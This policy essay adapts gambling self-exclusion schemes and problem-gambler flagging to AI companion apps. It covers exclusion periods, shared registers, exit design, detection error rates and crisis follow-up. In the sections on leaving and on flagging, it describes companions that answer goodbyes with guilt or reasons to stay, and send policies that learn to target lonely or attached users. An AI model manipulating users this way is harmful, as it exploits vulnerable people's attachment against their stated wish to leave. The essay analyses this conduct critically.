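The last row comes from Gamstop (2026) and *BetStop* (2026), the latter by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates online gambling in Australia. Of the 65,430 people who had ever registered with BetStop by 30 June 2026, 38% chose lifetime exclusion and 18% chose three months. SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling* (2026) reports that Gamstop now lets people who choose a five-year exclusion have it renewed automatically.

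Self-exclusion depends on recognising the person. BetStop checks her name, date of birth and address against an official document, and verifies her email address and phone number. A betting company may hold only her name and either her address or her date of birth, and some of that may be out of date. Eccles cites an excluded person who lost more than A$70,000 after registering with a betting company under a different first name, email address and phone number. BetStop and the companies now use "fuzzy" matching, which can flag John Smith and Jon Smith as a possible match, but it won't catch someone who bets through a spouse's account.

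### What happens to people who enrol

Most of the evidence comes from surveys of users. In an Ipsos survey of Gamstop users, 75% had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). But 55% of respondents had registered in order to stop gambling online completely, according to Gamstop's summary (2024), and some of them would probably have managed it without Gamstop. Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* reports that six in ten relied on Gamstop as their only support, so counselling can't explain their improvement, though their own determination could.

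The Australian figures are weaker. ACMA commissioned a survey of BetStop users and took the results as a sign that exclusion improves people's lives. SBC News' *ACMA hopeful self-exclusion figures will support BetStop review* (2025) reports that only 381 of the 12,876 people invited (3%) took part. People BetStop had helped may have been more likely to respond.

Some people gamble despite excluding themselves. In the Ipsos survey, 8% of more than 4,600 users said they had used unlicensed or illegal sites, according to a Gamstop newsletter. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, found a much higher figure in Sweden, where 38% of the online gamblers who had used the national register, Spelpaus, said they had gambled while excluded. They surveyed people who gamble online, so they would have missed many who registered and then quit. The true share is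 probably lower than 38%, but too many people get round these schemes to rely on exclusion to stop someone gambling.

Betting companies also fail to enforce self-exclusion. ACMA (2025) found that Unibet had not promptly closed the accounts of 954 excluded customers, 45 of which stayed open for at least 190 days. None of those customers could place a bet, but Unibet paid a penalty of just over A$1 million. Dabble kept the accounts of more than 150 excluded gamblers active and sent them over 800 marketing messages, according to *Dabble Pays A$1.07m Penalty For Self-Exclusion Failures* (2026). Evans (2026) reports in *BetStop failures put Palmerbet’s self exclusion controls under scrutiny* that inaccurate customer data let one excluded person keep access to Palmerbet for about 18 months.

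When self-excluded gamblers still receive marketing, the reasons are often mundane. In the Gambling Commission's *Ensuring self-excluded customers do not receive marketing materials*, companies blame outdated customer lists, staff who worked around the controls, and systems that confused exclusion with a short "time-out". The Commission says it is unlikely to accept that a company took all reasonable steps if one person's mistake was enough to let a message through. A companion company could make all of these errors, and the companion itself would be another source of them.

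Messages that aren't advertisements can also cause harm. Eccles heard that a notice about changes to a betting app's terms of use could cause an excluded person great distress. Other excluded people got push notifications because they hadn't deleted the app, or received a birthday offer during their exclusion. One company legally emailed promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended. The May draft of the Australian bill would cover push notifications and ban nearly all contact with people on the register, whatever the subject.

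### Most people at risk never enrol

A self-exclusion scheme can work well for its users but do little about the overall problem. Two years after BetStop opened, only 33.5% of people who had bet in the past year had heard of it. Even if everyone at risk who knew about it had signed up, it would have missed most of the people at risk.

Suppose 1,000 people are gambling harmfully, 100 of them exclude themselves, and 75 of those stop. The scheme's success rate among people who excluded themselves is 75%, but the total number gambling harmfully has fallen by 7.5%. If 30 of the 75 would have stopped without the scheme, it reduced the total by 45 people, or 4.5%.

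Companion users may be even less likely to enrol than gamblers, who often see alarming losses on their bank statements. According to research that Eccles cites, money problems were the main reason at-risk Australian bettors sought help, and somebody on a flat subscription won't have that prompt. Self-exclusion is worth offering because it is cheap and some people badly want it, but a company shouldn't be able to use it to justify sending everyone else more messages.

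### What AI products offer in 2026

No major AI provider appears to offer self-exclusion as of December 2026. Users can turn off notifications or delete their accounts, but they can turn notifications back on in seconds or sign up again. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and parents can set hours when a teenager can't use it, but an adult can't ask OpenAI to block her for six months and keep the block in place if she changes her mind. People can also usually lift the time limits they set for apps on their own phones.

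Companies know how to refuse users, as Character.AI and Meta have done with teenagers. Refusing adults who ask to be excluded would be easier in one respect, because they want the company to identify them, at least on the day they sign up for exclusion.

### Three levels of exclusion for companions

Suppose Anna has talked to an AI companion most nights for a year. She pays for the app, often stays up past 1 a.m., and has twice deleted it and come back after a notification. How much self-exclusion would help her depends on how much it covers.

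#### Blocking messages only

Anna opens the settings and chooses "no messages for six months". Code in the delivery system then blocks any message Sam would send first, along with marketing emails and messages from the app's other characters. The company also cancels queued messages and any timer set to trigger a message once the block ends. Anna can still open the app and talk to Sam whenever she likes.

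An ordinary notification switch does some of this, but with the block, Sam can't talk her into turning messages back on at midnight. To end the block early, she has to ask on the settings page and wait a day. After the six months, messages stay off until she turns them on.

The company needs no new information about her, because it already knows which account to stop messaging. She loses very little if she has made a mistake. Every companion provider should therefore have to offer this level, including providers of general assistants that message users first. It would have helped Anna on the two occasions when a notification brought her back, but it won't help on the nights when she opens the app because she can't sleep.

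#### Exclusion from one product

This time Anna asks the company to keep her out altogether. It closes her access that evening, stops charging her, refunds the unused part of her subscription and removes her from its marketing lists. If she tries to log in the next night, she can't reach Sam and sees only the date when she can ask to return and a link to support.

A user should be able to exclude herself for one, three, six or twelve months, and the period should be binding. One month is shorter than either gambling scheme allows, but there is no evidence yet on the right length for companions, and some people will only try a short break. Among under-25s registering with Gamstop, 38% choose the six-month minimum. Eccles rejected offering only lifetime bans partly because it might put people off registering.

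The company must also decide what to do with a year of conversations. Australian betting companies have to close an excluded customer's account permanently, but most people don't value their betting history. If excluding herself meant erasing Sam, Anna might never do it. The better default is to seal the conversations, so that neither she nor the marketing department can use them, and to delete them if she asks. Sealing does leave her something to come back to, but that seems acceptable if it gets more people to leave.

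Anna could get round the exclusion in two minutes by opening a new account with another email address. The company can compare her phone number, payment card and device with those on its exclusion list, which would stop a half-hearted attempt but not a determined one. A device check could also wrongly turn away her flatmate if they share a tablet. An auditor could test the basic check by excluding an account and then trying to register again with the same card.

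Exclusion should cover every companion the company runs, under any name. The Malta Gaming Authority's *The MGA publishes findings from thematic review on self-exclusion practices* describes an investigation that began after reports that excluded gamblers could still use other brands. The authority's testers posed as customers on 58 websites belonging to 20 licence holders. A companion company could create the same gap by launching a second app.

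Companies that sell AI companions should also have to offer this level of self-exclusion. It requires only data that they mostly have already, and it covers visits that blocking messages wouldn't prevent.

#### A register shared by providers

Anna's third option is to sign up once to be blocked from every companion app. This would matter to someone who leaves Sam and designs a near-copy in a rival app the next day. With hundreds of companion apps on sale, she can't exclude herself from each one separately.

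A shared register needs much more personal information, and not only from Anna. Laws against money laundering already require betting companies to verify who their customers are, but most companion apps need only an email address. To catch Anna whenever she opened an account, every app would have to identify each new user well enough to tell whether it was her. Millions of adults who never asked to be excluded would have to prove their identity to chat with a character.

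The list would also be sensitive, since it would name people trying to give up an AI relationship, perhaps a romantic or sexual one. BetStop reduces this risk by never sending its list to the companies. Each company submits its customers' details, and the register replies only if there is a match. Some betting companies would prefer to receive updates directly, but Eccles concluded that nobody could protect the data if nearly 200 firms of varying competence held copies. Companion start-ups would probably be no better at protecting it.

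Scrambling the data offers limited protection. Apps could convert each phone number into a fixed code, called a hash, and compare the codes. But there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and match each code to its number. To prevent this, the register would have to add a secret key that the companies never see and limit how many numbers each company can check. Even then, a yes-or-no answer reveals something about Anna to any app that checks her number.

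A more modest version could run through the phone. Anna would ask Apple or Google to stop her account from installing or opening apps in the companion category for six months. Apple or Google already has her account details, so no app would need her name, and nobody would have to build a central list. She could still reach companions through a web browser. Blocking software would prevent part of that access, and British gambling charities already recommend combining it with self-exclusion. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses a programme that combines Gamstop with blocking software and counselling, and concludes that it is working, although much of the evidence is self-reported.

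A compulsory register would be premature. There is too little evidence of harm from companions to justify identity checks for all adults, and some people would still get around the register. A block through the app store would give Anna much of the benefit with far less burden on everyone else, so regulators should try it first.

### When the companion is also a work tool

Anna's case would be harder if Sam were a persona she had set up in the general assistant she uses for her clients' accounts. Excluding her from the product would protect her evenings, but she might lose her job, so most people in that position would not sign up for exclusion.

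The provider could instead exclude Anna from the companion features. Code can delete or seal the persona, keep its memories out of new conversations, turn off voice calls and block outreach, but companionship in a conversation is hard to detect with code. If Anna writes "I'm exhausted, talk me through this tax return", she wants help with the return, and an assistant that refuses because she mentioned a feeling would be useless to her. If she pastes in a description of Sam and asks the assistant to play him, it should refuse, but she can reword the request until it doesn't.

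Partial exclusion will therefore be less reliable than exclusion from a dedicated app, and the provider should tell Anna so when she signs up. A limit on hours may work better for some people. Anna could keep access to the assistant from nine to six and lock herself out at night, when she never does accounts. If her employer supplies a separate work account, she could exclude her personal one completely.

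Exclusion schemes cannot reach people who host their own companions. Several of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed had built theirs from open-source code, and if the language model also runs on the user's own computer, no provider is involved. The most a developer can do is include a lock whose password a friend holds. Unlicensed gambling sites pose a similar problem, but a self-hosted companion is legal, and its owner may have put months of work into it. Banning such projects to make exclusion complete would do more harm than good.

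### Leaving all at once or gradually

People sometimes mourn an AI companion in a way they would not mourn a betting account. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users said the companion they knew had gone. Some described grief, and the moderators of the main Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. The company restored the feature the following month for people who had joined before the change. Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, surveyed 58 users of another companion app, Soulmate, as it closed. Some grieved, while others tried to rebuild their companion on a different platform.

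These people lost something they wanted to keep, whereas Anna is choosing to leave and can pick the day, so her distress may be milder. Still, the reports are a good reason not to assume that a sudden exit is harmless. The ChatGPT users who became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI are a more encouraging case, but few of them would have had a companion like Sam.

An immediate exit suits people who have decided to leave but don't trust themselves to stick to it. British gambling companies should let a customer exclude herself without a waiting period, because she may change her mind while she waits. Anna would have the same problem. A gradual exit gives her time to say goodbye, save a few conversations and arrange to see a friend, but it also gives Sam two more weeks to change her mind. Companions often respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or offering a reason to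 stay, and Anna could face this every day during those two weeks.

Nobody appears to have compared immediate exit with tapering. Until someone does, users should choose between them, with immediate exit as the default. Those who prefer to taper could have up to two weeks, with the daily limit falling from an hour to half an hour and then to fifteen minutes. Either way, the companion should stop messaging users first from day one. The end date should be fixed at the start so that a moving conversation on day thirteen can't postpone it, but users should be able to leave sooner.

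Some users will be in crisis when they ask to leave, or will talk to no one but the companion. The app should show them where to find human help, as British gambling companies must. It should also offer to notify a person they choose, and make the offer easy to decline. Only about one in ten BetStop users names a support person. Embarrassment is a common reason for not naming one, and it may be stronger for someone who would have to explain that she is leaving an AI boyfriend.

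### What the companion may say

Anna may want a last word from Sam, and cutting him off in mid-sentence would be needlessly harsh. But a farewell written by a language model may include a plea to stay, even if the prompt forbids it. The company should write the text in advance and let her decide whether to see it in Sam's voice or as a plain notice. For example, it could read: "You've chosen to stop until 5 June. I won't message you. Take care of yourself." The company shouldn't use the message to ask why she is going, say that Sam will be waiting or mention anything she will miss.

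During the exclusion, she should hear nothing from Sam. The company may still have to contact her about a refund or a data breach, and it should do so in its own name, with no picture of Sam and no link to the chat.

The company shouldn't tell Anna when the period ends. A message saying "Your break is over" would invite her to return after she had asked to be left alone, and it might be especially effective. The exclusion should continue until she asks to end it, on a web page rather than in a chat, and then waits a day. If she comes back, Sam can say "Hello, Anna. What would you like to talk about?" He shouldn't say that he missed her or ask where she has been, and he shouldn't write first unless she separately turns messages on.

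## Flagging vulnerable users

Self-exclusion protects only people who ask for it, and most people at risk never do. British gambling companies therefore also have to watch for customers whose gambling may be harming them, flag their accounts and intervene. An AI companion company could do the same, and would have more evidence, because its users tell the companion how they feel. But many of its flags would be wrong, and it could misuse the correct ones.

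### What gambling companies must watch for

The binding rules are in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, most of which took effect in September 2022. Companies must monitor customers from the moment they open an account, using at least seven kinds of indicator. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), which companies must take into account, gives examples of each.

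| Indicator | Examples of warning signs |
|---|---|
| Spend | Losing or depositing far more than other customers |
| Patterns of spend | Binges, rising deposits, large sums on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Longer sessions, gambling overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic betting |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, complaints about not winning, asking for a bonus after a loss |
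| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated time-outs, earlier self-exclusions, limits too high to matter |
| Account indicators | Failed deposits, several payment methods, rarely withdrawing winnings |

Companies must also consider circumstances that make a customer vulnerable, such as illness, bereavement or losing a job. They don't have to screen everyone for these, but they must act on what they learn. In one of the Commission's examples, a customer mentions a recent bereavement and says they are struggling with their gambling, but the company keeps offering them bonuses.

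Some companies combine the signs into a score. Five large operators developed a system that rates nine markers, including late-night gambling and failed deposits, each from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk). A total of 8 or 9 puts the customer at the first level of intervention, 10 to 14 at the second and 15 or more at the third, according to *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022). A customer with the worst rating on three markers and zero on the rest would score 9 and stay at the first level. In one study of the system, fewer than 1% of players scored high enough for any intervention on an average day.

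The company's response must match the strength of the signs. It might begin by showing the customer how much she has spent or suggesting a deposit limit. If that doesn't work, it could phone her, send less marketing or require her to set a limit. Once it finds strong indicators of harm, it must stop direct marketing to her and prevent her from accepting new bonuses, a duty in force since February 2023. It may also have to close her account. If the first signs are severe, the company should go straight to the stronger steps.

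Software has to act on strong indicators automatically, because harm can grow while a case waits for staff review. The company must then review each case manually and let the customer contest the decision.

Each company defines "strong indicators" for itself, so it could choose a definition that hardly any customers meet. To guard against this, the Commission requires companies to check that the number of customers they contact is at least in line with the published rate of problem gambling for that activity.

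### How well detection and intervention work

Auer and Griffiths tested whether account data can identify problem gamblers. They matched the betting records of 1,287 online casino customers with their answers to a standard nine-question screening test, then trained two models to predict who had a problem. Problem gamblers lost more per session, made more deposits per session and emptied their accounts more often.

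*Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.73 for the better model. This means the model would score a randomly chosen problem gambler higher than a randomly chosen other customer 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A model that gets more than a quarter of such pairs wrong is a weak basis for a serious decision about one person, though Auer and Griffiths call its accuracy high. The customers had also sought out the test on the casino's responsible gambling pages, so they may differ from people who never look there.

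Other studies use self-exclusion as a sign of a gambling problem, but it is a poor measure. Auer and Griffiths cite research in which about half of the people who closed their accounts for six months had opened them within the previous week. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review from November 2026, notes that studies of harm detection check their results against proxies such as self-exclusion rather than clinical diagnoses. The behaviours used as warning signs seem sensible enough. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, an earlier review, finds that high-risk gamblers differ from others in how much they spend, when they gamble and whether they cancel withdrawals.

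It is less clear that intervening helps. *The Efficacy of Three Modalities of Internet-Based Psychotherapy* describes a randomised trial on the poker site Winamax that offered online help to problem gamblers who hadn't sought it. Most participants dropped out, and no form of help did significantly better than a waiting list. Stopping marketing has somewhat better support. The Australian bettors who opted out of it reported betting less, though that trial had serious flaws.

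### Can a problem gambler consent to marketing?

If problem gamblers couldn't validly consent to marketing, companies would have a strong legal reason to identify them. A British case has tested whether they can consent. The claimant, known as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming and had overcome his problem by early 2019. He sued the company, arguing that it had used his data and sent him marketing without valid consent, and that this made him gamble and lose more.

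In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. The judge accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. On that view, a company with a flawless consent procedure could still break the law, because it can't know each customer's state of mind.

In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*. It held that consent depends on what the person communicated and how the company asked, both judged objectively. The company must show that the choice was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but need not prove what the customer was actually thinking. The court worried that the High Court's test would be impossible to comply with, and not only for gambling companies. For example, a customer might tick a box because somebody was blackmailing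 him.

The court also held that a company's knowledge of a customer's vulnerability doesn't affect whether he consented. But it suggested that using his data might be unfair, and therefore unlawful, if the company knew or should have known that something had compromised his ability to choose. The betting company had accepted that it couldn't rely on its "legitimate interests", another legal basis for using data, to market to someone it had reason to know was a problem gambler.

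The courts have yet to decide RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly. On 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave him permission for a further appeal on part of his case. The issues listed in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) include whether consent has a subjective element.

For now, a British user who turns on a companion's messages during a crisis has probably consented to them, so opt-in rules won't protect her. The court's comments on fairness also give companies an incentive not to check for vulnerable users, because a company that flags a user as vulnerable and keeps messaging her may be in a worse legal position than one that never checked. The words "should have known" reduce that incentive, and a duty to monitor users, like the one gambling companies have, would remove most of it.

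### Signals a companion company could use

Nobody appears to have measured how well different signals predict harm to users of AI companions, so the ratings below are judgements based partly on the gambling research.

| Signal | Innocent explanations | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions late at night | Shift work, insomnia, travel | Weak alone, better if they increase over several weeks |
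| Saying goodbye but staying | Politeness, or a reply that kept the user talking | Weak |
| Repeatedly deleting the app and coming back | A new phone, lack of storage | Fairly strong |
| Saying they are lonely | A passing mood | Weak, because it is an ordinary reason to use a companion |
| Saying they want to stop but can't | A joke, role-play | Strong |
| Talking about suicide or self-harm | Fiction, past events | Uncertain, but too serious to ignore |

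Some evidence supports treating heavy use as a sign of vulnerability. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heavy use may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may have used it more. This uncertainty matters less for a flag, which only has to identify people at risk.

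Heavy use alone would flag many of the wrong people. Phang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, even among heavy users, only a small group used ChatGPT in a highly emotional way.

A failed goodbye may reflect the companion's behaviour more than the user's. If an app used the "one more thing" reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested, it would record failed goodbyes from many healthy users. A regulator could still use its count of failed goodbyes as evidence about the app.

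### Finding overreliance in conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what software can detect in companion chats. The study covers 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI. Annotators marked the users' messages for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, and separately for harm linked to the companion.

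At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm appeared in only 10.5%. The two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances. Companion apps are meant to be used this way, so a flag based on these two behaviours would mark a large share of contented users.

The researchers then asked three open language models to find each of the 14 behaviours. At least one version of the test gave satisfactory results for 12 of them. Every version missed the other two, which were returning compulsively to the app and saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people. The conversations contained only one example of the first and five of the second, too few to conclude that software can't detect them. A company would find compulsive return more easily in its record of visits than in the text.

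In real use, a larger share of the messages these detectors flag would probably be false alarms. One in five of the test messages showed the behaviour being tested for, but most of the behaviours are much rarer in actual conversations. For example, the annotators found emotional dependence on the AI in 178 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.4%. If a detector finds 90% of such messages in the test, and 90% of the messages it flags are correct, then it wrongly flags 2.5% of the other messages. Across all 12,726 messages, it would flag about 160 real cases and 314 false ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. The true share might be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative test examples difficult.

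Role-play is another source of error. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts of pure storytelling by hand. A company would have to do this automatically, or it might flag someone because her character in a vampire story can't live without her lover.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns rather than single messages, and increasing the response gradually. Their data support this, since just five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed possible overreliance.

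### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It warns that its estimates may change substantially, and that finding a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. It doesn't publish how often its detection is right.

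OpenAI's more impressive figures measure how ChatGPT responds, not how reliably the company can identify attached users. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score for emotional reliance, which measures how often the model's replies meet OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations, rose from 0.507 to 0.976 between two versions of GPT-5. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions possibly extending them to biology and cyber safety, but not to emotional reliance.

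No company that sells only companions appears to have published comparable estimates. The share of conversations with signs of harm in Nguyen and colleagues' sample is 70 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures measure different things in different products, so neither can serve as a benchmark. Unlike the Gambling Commission, a regulator of companions therefore has no agreed rate against which to check how many users a company flags.

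### A worked example with 100,000 users

In this invented example, 3% of an app's 100,000 users are at risk. The company's flag has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it marks 80% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unmarked.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 87,300 | 87,900 |
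| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really at risk is:

2,400 / (2,400 + 9,700) ≈ 0.198

Only about one in five flagged users is at risk, even though the flag seems accurate. Users who are not at risk are so much more common that flagging 10% of them by mistake produces most of the flags.

For each at-risk user it marks, the flag also marks about four who are fine. Acting on it is worthwhile if the action helps an at-risk user more than four times as much as it harms someone marked by mistake. Muting outreach could plausibly meet that condition. Under a weekly cap, the 9,700 people would lose at most one message a week, and they could still open the app and talk. That one message might bring back someone who is struggling to stay away. Nobody has measured either effect, but the harm from a mistake is clearly small.

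Closing accounts would almost certainly fail the test. The company would take a companion away from 9,700 people who were not at risk, and some of them would grieve, as Replika's users did in 2023. The 2,400 at-risk users might not benefit either, since a sudden loss could be hardest on the most attached. For nine in ten closures to be correct at the same sensitivity, the flag would need a specificity of about 99.7%. Manual review would catch some mistakes, but at ten minutes per account it would take about 2,000 hours, and staff would have to read thousands of people's private conversations.

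The example is also optimistic, because a flag this good would normally need a model with an AUC of at least 0.85, well above the 0.73 of the better casino model. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.73 would find only about a third of at-risk users at the same specificity, and about one in ten of the users it flagged would be at risk.

Prevalence matters even more. If only 0.15% of users were at risk, the original flag would mark 120 of them and 9,985 users who were not at risk, or 83 mistakes for each correct flag. Even muting would be hard to justify at that error rate, so a company should first estimate how common the problem is among its own users.

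### Keeping the flag away from growth teams

A send policy can learn to favour lonely or attached users without being designed to, and a list of flagged accounts would make that easier. The company should therefore keep the flag in the delivery system, where it can only block messages. The growth team, which tries to increase use of the app, should not have access to the flag, nor should the models that choose recipients or write the text. The block should cover all the company's apps, as the Gambling Commission expects betting companies to extend a marketing stop across their group where relevant.

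Keeping the flag from the growth team has limits. The team could work out who is flagged by checking who gets no messages, or build its own version of the flag from the same records of late-night visits. The rule should therefore cover the underlying signals as well as the flag. A company could use either to hold messages back, but not to choose who gets a message, when it arrives or what it contains. An auditor could check the inputs to the send policy, then compare the list of flagged accounts with the delivery logs.

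Another option is to protect everyone equally through opt-ins and caps, without flagging anyone. This avoids creating a sensitive list or guessing at anyone's mental state. But a user who opted in while she was well would keep getting a weekly message during a bad spell, as long as she answered. A flag that only mutes outreach would add protection for her with little downside for others.

### Limiting what the company reads

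A companion company already processes users' conversations to generate replies, but searching them for signs of loneliness or dependence is a different use that many people would find intrusive. RTM argued that data revealing his gambling problem needed the extra legal protection given to sensitive information such as health data, but the Court of Appeal did not decide that question. Some users might stop confiding in a companion if they learned that doing so could lead to restrictions.

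The least intrusive approach is to start with signals that don't require reading conversations, such as visit times, repeated reinstallations and changes to message settings. Software could then search the text only for statements that the user wants to stop and signs of a crisis. This would miss people whose dependence shows only in how they talk, but it would avoid flagging everyone who tells a companion about a lonely weekend.

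Flags should expire, perhaps after 90 days without new signs, because vulnerability is often temporary. The company should also tell the user what it has done, for example: "We've paused messages from your companion because you've often been up late. You can turn them back on in settings." Some people at risk will turn them back on, but that is acceptable when four in five flags may be wrong. A user who has said she wants to stop should have to wait a day before turning messages back on, as she would after blocking them herself.

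### When a user in crisis goes quiet

Suppose a user tells her companion that she has thought about killing herself, then closes the app and doesn't return for two days. Several state laws already require the company to refer her to a crisis service during the conversation, but a strict mute would prevent any follow-up.

The companion could ask how she is, as a friend would. She might answer it even if she would ignore a stranger. But "I'm worried about you, please talk to me" is also a very effective way to bring someone back, and a company could describe almost any emotional message as a safety check. The model might also respond badly if she said things had got worse.

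A better exception would allow only safety messages with fixed wording that clinicians have approved. The company would send one message in its own name, with a crisis line number and no link to the chat. Because other people may see the user's phone, the notification should not mention suicide. The company should publish the wording and how many messages it sends, so that a sudden rise would prompt questions.

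The company can also ask her on Tuesday, while she is still there, whether she wants a check-in the next day and whether it may contact someone she trusts. If she says yes to the check-in, she has requested that message, so the limits on outreach don't apply. Asking is better than guessing two days later what she would have wanted, although some people in crisis won't answer.

Mistakes will be common here too. A novelist who gets a crisis number because of a scene she was drafting loses very little, so the company can send the message on fairly weak evidence. It should have stronger evidence before calling the emergency services, because an unexpected visit from the police could frighten or endanger someone. The Gambling Commission expects betting companies to have a process for escalating suicide risk, including to the emergency services where necessary. A companion company should have one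 too, with a trained person on duty at night to decide whether to call them.
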